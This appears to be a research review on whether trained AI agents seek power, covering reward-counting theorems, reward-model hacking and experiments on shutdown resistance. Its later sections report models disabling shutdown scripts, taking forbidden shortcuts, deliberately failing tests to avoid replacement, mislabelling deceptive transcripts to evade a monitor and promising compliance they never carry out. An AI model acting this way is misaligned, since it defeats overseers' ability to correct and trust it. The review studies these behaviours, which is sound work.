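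Brown and Young provide evidence that trained agents can have fairly consistent preferences in new situations. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 combinations that had not occurred in training. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. This makes it reasonable to describe these agents as having goals, at least in small mazes, although they never faced a choice about shutdown.

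### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly from the compatible set. A weaker assumption, that all goals in the same orbit are equally likely, would be enough for the counting argument. Without even that, we can infer little about probability from the proportion n/(n + 1). In the example with nine rooms, suppose training is 20 times as likely to produce the goal that favours shutdown as any one of the other nine. The agent then shuts down with probability 20/29, or 69%.

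CoinRun is evidence against a uniform draw from the reward functions that agree with the designers' in the training levels. Countless such functions reward something arbitrary in the test levels, such as standing on a particular platform. If each were equally likely, agents from different runs would head for different places, but they consistently ran right.

Brown and Young found that the features of the training objects and the order of training both influenced later choices. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. They explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the rewarded object reaches a target value.

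In a simplified version, all features start at 0, are equally easy to learn, and share each increase equally. The target is 1. Training on a red cross gives 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "cross". If the agent then trains on a black cross, "cross" already supplies 0.5, so the two features split the remaining 0.5, which raises "cross" to 0.75 and "black" to 0.25. When the agent then chooses between a red ring and a black ring, it tends to prefer the red one, although its latest training rewarded black.

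Brown and Young's full model, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. So compatible goals are not equally likely, and researchers can partly predict which ones training will favour. But the details depend on the set-up. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one training run for each sequence of objects.

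### Can the agent move between old and new states?

The theorem assumes that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state that training visited. The argument doesn't need this assumption if n counts only the revisitable states that training missed. If the agent can return to rewards it saw in training, it has one more alternative to shutdown, and the swaps still work.

Movement in the other direction is a bigger problem. Suppose that in training an agent could collect a reward of 1 and finish, or go through a door into an unvisited region with a shutdown state and a single room. It always took the reward. One goal that fits this behaviour gives 0.9 to shutdown and 0 to the room. Swapping these two rewards makes the room worth 0.9 per step, or about 9 in total for γ = 0.9. Under this new goal, the agent should have gone through the door, so the goal does not fit its behaviour in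 training.

Skalse and colleagues identified this limit, and Krakovna and Kramar's stated assumptions do not rule out such a door. CoinRun avoids the problem because the agent can't leave a training level for a test level. The theorem therefore applies better to a separate environment that the agent enters after training than to an unexplored part of the training environment, such as the far end of the corridor.

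### How far ahead does the goal look?

A revisitable state counts towards n only if V is greater than 1. If the agent needs d steps to reach a room and then stays there, V is γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ), so rooms up to 22 steps away count when γ = 0.9, but only rooms one step away count when γ = 0.5. If three of the nine rooms are one step away and the other six are 2 to 22 steps away, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces n from 9 to 3 and the guaranteed share from nine tenths to three quarters.

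Langosco and colleagues used γ = 0.999 for CoinRun, which would easily satisfy the assumption, but the discount rate used in training does not necessarily determine the time horizon of the learned goal. Some goals also concern events that can happen only once. In the corridor, all four outcomes end the episode, so none can be revisited and this theorem does not apply. The earlier arguments about counting final outcomes still apply.

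The sign of the rewards matters even more. Suppose the ten states are worth −1 to −10 in some order, with γ = 0.9 and every room one step away. The agent receives the shutdown reward once, while the discounted rewards for staying in a room add up to ten times the reward for a single step there. Nine tenths of the goals now favour shutdown. In the remaining tenth, shutdown is worth −10 and ties with staying in the room worth −1.

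### When exploration or shaping brings the region into training

If exploration leads the learner to the shutdown choice during training, that state is no longer new, and the free swaps no longer work. Every compatible goal must then make the action that training reinforced there optimal, whether that is shutting down or staying active. If training covers only some of the rooms, n is the number of rooms it leaves out.

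Potential-based shaping can also bring the agent into the region, but it doesn't change which policies are best. A bonus that isn't later cancelled out can do the same and also change which action training reinforces there. Neither kind of shaping determines whether the agent has a goal or how far into the future that goal extends.

A region should count as part of training only if the learner visits it often enough for mistakes there to noticeably lower the average return. Krakovna and Kramar divide states into visited and unvisited, and assume that the policy acts optimally in all the visited ones. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result shows that a policy can act badly in a rarely visited state and still come very close to the best average return.

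### Reward models have rare states too

When developers fit a reward model to human judgements, the reward model also has to generalise. Suppose one response in 10,000 in its training data uses a trick, and the model scores such responses 5 points too high. This adds only 0.0025 (25/10,000) to its average squared error, so correcting the mistake would barely improve the fit. But a program that draws 10,000 similar responses and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of drawing at least one that uses the trick. If it does, and the scores would otherwise differ by less than 5 points, it will keep a response that uses the trick. A policy trained on these scores can learn to use the trick all the time.

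*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can be accurate on average over the judged examples and still mislead training, because the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent among them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalisation gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that even a mediocre score for a bad response can slow learning, because the policy may stall near that response on its way to better ones.

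Experiments with language models show a gap opening during training between the rewarded score and performance on a separate test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards from a scoring rubric. At first, both the rubric score and the score on a separate, harder test rose. The test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%.

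Ordinary checks can miss such errors. *CriticHack* (2026) found that a visual reward model for robots had errors in the cases that optimisation made more common, and that the evaluation masked those errors.

Wider exploration can make this worse. It trains the policy in more states, but people may not have judged any examples from those states, so the rewards there are guesses. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that, in small grid environments, reinforcement learning did not correct failures caused by imperfect rewards, and concluded that standard improvements to exploration may not be enough to resolve them.

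Developers can collect new judgements on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. This slows the decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before. Developers can also train several reward models and compare their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that models with similar performance on their training data may disagree sharply once the policy moves away from it. Disagreement can therefore serve as a warning, but it can't reveal an error that all the models share. Lowering the reward wherever the models disagree also discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar states, whereas an exploration bonus encourages it to enter them.

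## Whether wider reach predicts instrumental behaviour

Turner expected more capable training to produce more policies that stay active and keep their options open. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. More capable training reaches distant outcomes with less reward shaping.
2. Designers can therefore redirect such training under more reward functions.
3. Most distant outcomes require an agent to stay active or gain options first.
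4. The reward functions designers choose are typical members of their orbits.
5. A trained policy pursues the outcomes its reward function favours.

Language models support the claim that more capable learners need less shaping, since many now learn from a reward for the final answer alone. It is less certain that designers can redirect a learner to any outcome, because a pretrained model may need no shaping for one target and a great deal for another that is just as far away. Even if they could, Turner's conclusion would follow only if the other premises also held, and critics have challenged each of them.

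### Counting the outcomes that require staying active

The Pac-Man example relies on counting final states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) shows how easily such a count can change. He replaces the single state that represents shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as stages of counting sheep. An agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems about ideal agents imply that agents will tend to go there.

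Thorstad sees two possible responses. If Turner's side accepts this result, designers can easily fix dangerous agents by teaching them about Dreamland. If it replies that an intelligent agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, much like a single shutdown state, then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do.

The corridor example has the same weakness. Suppose we split the near outcome N into nine outcomes that differ only in the colour of the wall where the episode ends. If the reward of 1 can be on any one outcome, walking to the room is now best for three of the twelve possible reward functions, instead of three of four. Designers would probably never reward one wall colour over another, so it seems reasonable to count the nine outcomes as one. But that relies on knowing what designers want, and the count was supposed to work without that knowledge.

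Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much of the argument still holds if an agent maximises expected utility and almost nothing else is known about its goals. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position makes available every distribution that another does, and some that the other doesn't, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose it. Staying alive usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent can often do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. In the corridor, the correct turn at any of the first 19 forks also meets it, because the agent can still reach N by taking a wrong turn later. The correct turn at the last fork does not, because the agent can no longer reach N after taking it.

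Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In a ten-outcome example adapted from his proof, one action lets the agent rule out a single outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. A second action lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. Which action gives more useful power depends on the agent's goal. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other nine is certain to be satisfied with the first action, but has only a 92% chance with the second. An agent that wants just one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it with the first action and a 25% chance with the second.

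The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal, unless seeking it has serious drawbacks or the agent's prospects are already very good. Tarsney thinks the argument may predict relatively little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power. Wide training reach does not determine which of these situations an agent will be in after release, because that also depends on what people and other systems can do to stop it.

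### Which rewards designers choose

Counting reward functions gives a probability only if every reward function in the orbit is equally likely. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The four values can be assigned in 24 ways, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. Adding more possible crimes would raise that share, but it would not make this person any more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks that, similarly, an intelligent agent with reasonably good training does not have acceptable values just by luck.

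In 2021, Turner accepted that designers who know a lot about the objectives they will specify could rule out most of the orbit. But he thought it risky to rely on this, because designers often do not know what an objective will lead to. His worry is reasonable, but designers can make mistakes without those mistakes being spread evenly over an orbit.

Counting outcomes could also underestimate how often a full-reach learner goes far. Turner noted that training that is easy to redirect is often more economically useful because it suits more tasks. If designers in the corridor put the reward on N in 90% of projects, the learner goes far in only 10% of them, but it goes far in 95% if that is how often designers want a far outcome. Neither figure depends on three of the four outcomes being far away.

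Developers want agents that can carry out long tasks, so their design choices may well favour distant outcomes. But an agent only needs to stay active until its task ends. A reward for finishing a three-hour task gives an agent a reason to keep running for those three hours, but no reason to resist shutdown after that.

### Learned goals and reward functions

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with Turner. He argued that agents show instrumental behaviour when they pursue goals they have learned, and that the goals that training can produce are very different from the reward functions designers can write. He gave the hypothetical case of neural networks that are very good at learning to follow rules about actions and very bad at learning to plan for consequences. Training such networks could succeed on almost every reward function without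 producing policies that try to survive or gain options.

Ngo also considered optimal policies a poor guide to real ones. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the strategy game StarCraft, yet could confidently predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world. Turner replied that an idealised model is a useful starting point. He argued that people can see that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody shuts the agent down, so a superintelligent agent could see it too. But he agreed that the learning algorithm's tendencies affect which goals emerge.

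Turner later added a note saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen had been "a serious error" that made his own work much less useful. He still finds the theorems interesting, but now sees them as results about the utility functions inside a planning agent, expressed in the concepts the agent uses to plan, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

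The 2021 criterion did not assume optimal policies, so this concession does not refute it. But the criterion concerns what happens when designers permute rewards. If Turner's later view is right, counting reward functions is informative only to the extent that permuting the rewards also permutes the learned goals. That connection can be weak, as in CoinRun, where agents rewarded for reaching the coin learned to run right.

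A policy that has learned the wrong goal may still need to stay active to achieve it. A policy may also have no clear goal, only a collection of habits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that such an agent could still seek power. They argue that training selects habits for their usefulness, so the habits may include dangerous instrumental behaviour, and that an agent that can plan should recognise the value of power anyway. The point about habits is convincing where the agent could benefit from such behaviour during training, but weaker for states training never visited, where a habit would have to carry over from other states. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite the result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, which relies on the count that Ngo and Thorstad dispute.

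An agent with a clear goal may still decide against a useful means of achieving it. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He adds that arguments for existential risk require the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

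Turner's conclusion about staying active does not require an agent to take extreme measures to do so. An agent that makes 20 right turns to reach F2 is showing instrumental behaviour, but this does not suggest that it would harm anyone to keep walking. If true, the five premises would support a prediction about how common instrumental behaviour is, but not about how much an agent would sacrifice for it.

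### The forecast that dense feedback will restrain agents

Some participants in online debates about AI safety make a forecast that seems to contradict Turner's. They argue that evolution shaped humans with extremely sparse feedback, since only reproduction counted, and that this left room for open-ended ambitions. Developers can give AI systems feedback that is thousands or millions of times denser, so they predict that heavy reward shaping will keep instrumental behaviour within narrow limits and easy to steer.

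*Instrumentality* here means the extent to which a model takes actions only as steps towards something else. The essay *instrumentality makes agents agenty* argues that a game-playing agent that gets its first reward after thousands of steps must learn a policy made up almost entirely of such actions. A model that predicts text is graded on each prediction immediately, so it has no apparent incentive to take actions that only help later. *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* adds that broad, immediate feedback narrows the set of goals compatible with training, which leaves fewer undesirable ones for a model to learn.

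This reasoning is plausible for text prediction, but less plausible when developers train the same model to carry out long tasks. The forecast also assumed that reinforcement learning with sparse rewards would not work well. It often works well for language models, but only after pretraining has given them dense feedback on an enormous amount of text.

Dense feedback may also miss the states that matter. In the example with a shutdown state and nine rooms, suppose training covered six of the rooms but never the choice about shutdown. The guaranteed share of compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown would fall only from nine tenths to three quarters. A few training episodes that rewarded the agent for choosing to shut down would do more to discourage it from avoiding shutdown than any amount of feedback elsewhere. Feedback that the agent can keep collecting may itself give it a reason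 to stay active, as with the hypothetical agent that earns rewards for steps towards shutdown and never shuts down.

Turner's claim about how much shaping a learner needs and the dense-feedback forecast of how much it gets could both be true. Developers might score every step a very capable learner takes, even if it needs no shaping to reach a distant outcome.

Opponents of the forecast reply that useful agents have to invent their own subgoals, because no training programme can cover every task. One of those subgoals may be to avoid being switched off before the work is done. Experiments have tested whether current models try to avoid shutdown.

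### The 2021 forecast and the shutdown experiments

In 2021, Turner predicted that embodied agents of the time would not learn the kind of survival behaviour his theorems describe, because reinforcement learning could neither find the states where that behaviour matters nor generalise to them. He wrote that people should start to worry about instrumental subgoals in practice once this changed. He considered it a warning sign if designers could easily redirect training in real-world settings over longer and longer periods.

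The prediction about agents at the time was unlikely to be wrong, because programs that learned to play Atari games had no access to their own off switches and so had no opportunity to learn to protect them. Language models with access to a computer do have that opportunity. Their pretraining data also covers shutdown commands, scripts and file permissions, so they do not need to discover them by exploration.

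In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. The models had to solve a series of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a message that their next request would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still went on to later problems, for instance by disabling the script. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

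Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the user's prompt told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate only to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave the instruction priority over all others. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers set general rules, than in the user's prompt. An earlier report on this research, *shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always end it.

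Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined the reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the same environment. The model resisted shutdown to complete what it treated as its main task, and stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, resistance also disappeared when the models were told that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more in that case.

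Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of what happened, but the behaviour was still instrumental in a narrow sense. The models circumvented the script because a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing the problems. This is the kind of reasoning Turner described, except that the goal came from a prompt and changed when someone reworded the prompt. The behaviour does not show that reinforcement learning gave the models a tendency to preserve themselves across many goals.

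Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The models could not do significant harm in this experiment, the evidence came from a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. More recent studies have used a much wider range of tasks.

### When models break rules to finish a task

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to save a machine-learning run from a cost-control shutdown. It could export the results and request an extension, or disable the shutdown controls. In another, it had to cover a budget shortfall and could take credits from a different team without permission. Programs checked what the agent had done, so the results did not depend on the reasons it gave.

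The researchers ran each task in eight versions, with three attempts per model. They counted 86 shortcuts across 1,680 attempts (5.1%). The table shows how many occurred in each version, out of 210 attempts.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but with vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
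| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two versions that permitted the shortcut are the most informative about motive. Agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it did not, so usefulness seems to have mattered. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, because the shortcut was then the only way to succeed. Dramatic language about the stakes had almost no effect. A review of the records supported the count in 83 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first.

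Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In a follow-up where the official route was blocked, reminding the two Gemini models of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 attempts to 4 in 18. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

These results support the idea that agents respond to instrumental incentives, at least while working on a task. They do not show whether the same behaviour emerges under many different final goals, as Turner's argument requires. Some of the shortcuts, such as submitting a job from the wrong account, are also very different from staying active or gaining lasting power.

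*SysAdmin* (2026) found even less in a set of system administration tasks, where an automated judge detected power-seeking in 1.82% of cases. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered the figure further. The models readily showed such behaviour when the researchers directed them towards instrumental goals, so the low rate does not simply reflect a failure to detect it.

### When the decision concerns the agent itself

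*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports much higher rates. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about the agent's own future, such as whether to shut down, accept retraining or pass its work to a replacement. The researchers tested 15 models and found what they call self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

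Part of the gap with the earlier studies comes from the design. Every scenario combines at least seven of eight pressures that might encourage self-preservation, such as permanent deletion and the absence of any review. The definition is also broad enough to include agents that protest and then comply, and agents that hand the decision back to the person who delegated it. Agents that handed the decision back made up 43% of the cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, whose overall rate was 61%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deferring in this way can be reasonable.

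To find out what the agents were protecting, the researchers changed one feature of a scenario at a time. In these scenarios, agents blocked the required outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced permanent deletion and 12% when they faced only a restricted mode. They deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and 5% when the score had no such consequence. When labelling transcripts to train a lie detector, they mislabelled deceptive ones 21% of the time if the detector would monitor them, and 7% if it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

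Ambiguous instructions explain these results less well than they explain the original shutdown experiments, because the task stays the same and only the consequences for the agent change. But self-preservation was often not the reason agents resisted. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% if the memory contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another scenario, agents opposed a cost cut in 51% of episodes when it would remove them and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool.

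The agents' written statements matched their actions in only 43% of the self-preservation cases. In another 35%, they promised to take the required step but never took it. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He notes that GPT-4o, when asked to imagine having to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give people tumours for research. That refusal shows that a model can recognise an unacceptable plan, but not how it would act with tools.

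The rate was highest, at 69%, for decisions to give up access or computing resources, and near the middle of the range for accepting shutdown. This fits the idea that agents keep useful options open, though some types of decision had only a few scenarios. The differences between models are harder to reconcile with a simple link to capability. Gemini 4 Argon had a far lower rate than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. Safety training could explain these differences, so they do not refute Turner's inference, but they show that wider reach, if it encourages instrumental behaviour at all, is not the main influence on how much of it appears in released models.

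### Following one model through training

Finished models differ in data, size and training all at once, which confounds comparisons between them. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided some of these differences by following a single model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through its training. They gave 16 saved versions the same 76 written scenarios, about topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judged whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour.

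The share of such answers was 25.0% after training on worked examples and 38.2% after training on preferred responses. It peaked at 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. Compared with the version trained only on worked examples, the final model stopped showing the behaviour in 13 scenarios and started showing it in three. A larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%, but the researchers did not test the versions in between.

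The size of this fall is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning steadily increases instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct mathematics or code does little to encourage a model to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, and may narrow the range of what it writes. A second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, against 88% for the final version, so the decline is more certain than the height of the peak. The model also only described what it would do, so it may have become less likely to express such reasoning but no less likely to act on it.

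The study is also a limited test of Turner's claim because it varied the stage of training and did not measure which outcomes the model could reach or how much shaping it would have needed to reach them. No published study appears to have varied either of these alone and then measured instrumental behaviour.

Researchers could test whether wider reach predicts instrumental behaviour by training copies of one language model on the same long tasks, with the same reward for success. They could give some copies a better exploration method, to change how much shaping they need, and give others partial credit for intermediate steps, to change how much shaping they receive. They would then move the reward to different outcomes and retrain the copies to see which ones follow it.

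Finally, every copy would get clear instructions and face the same choice about shutdown, having faced no such choices in training. Turner's inference predicts that copies which reach distant outcomes unaided will avoid shutdown more often, and the dense-feedback forecast is that copies with partial credit will avoid it less often. The researchers would have to compare copies that are equally good at the tasks, since a more skilled agent might avoid shutdown more often only because it is better at getting around the controls.
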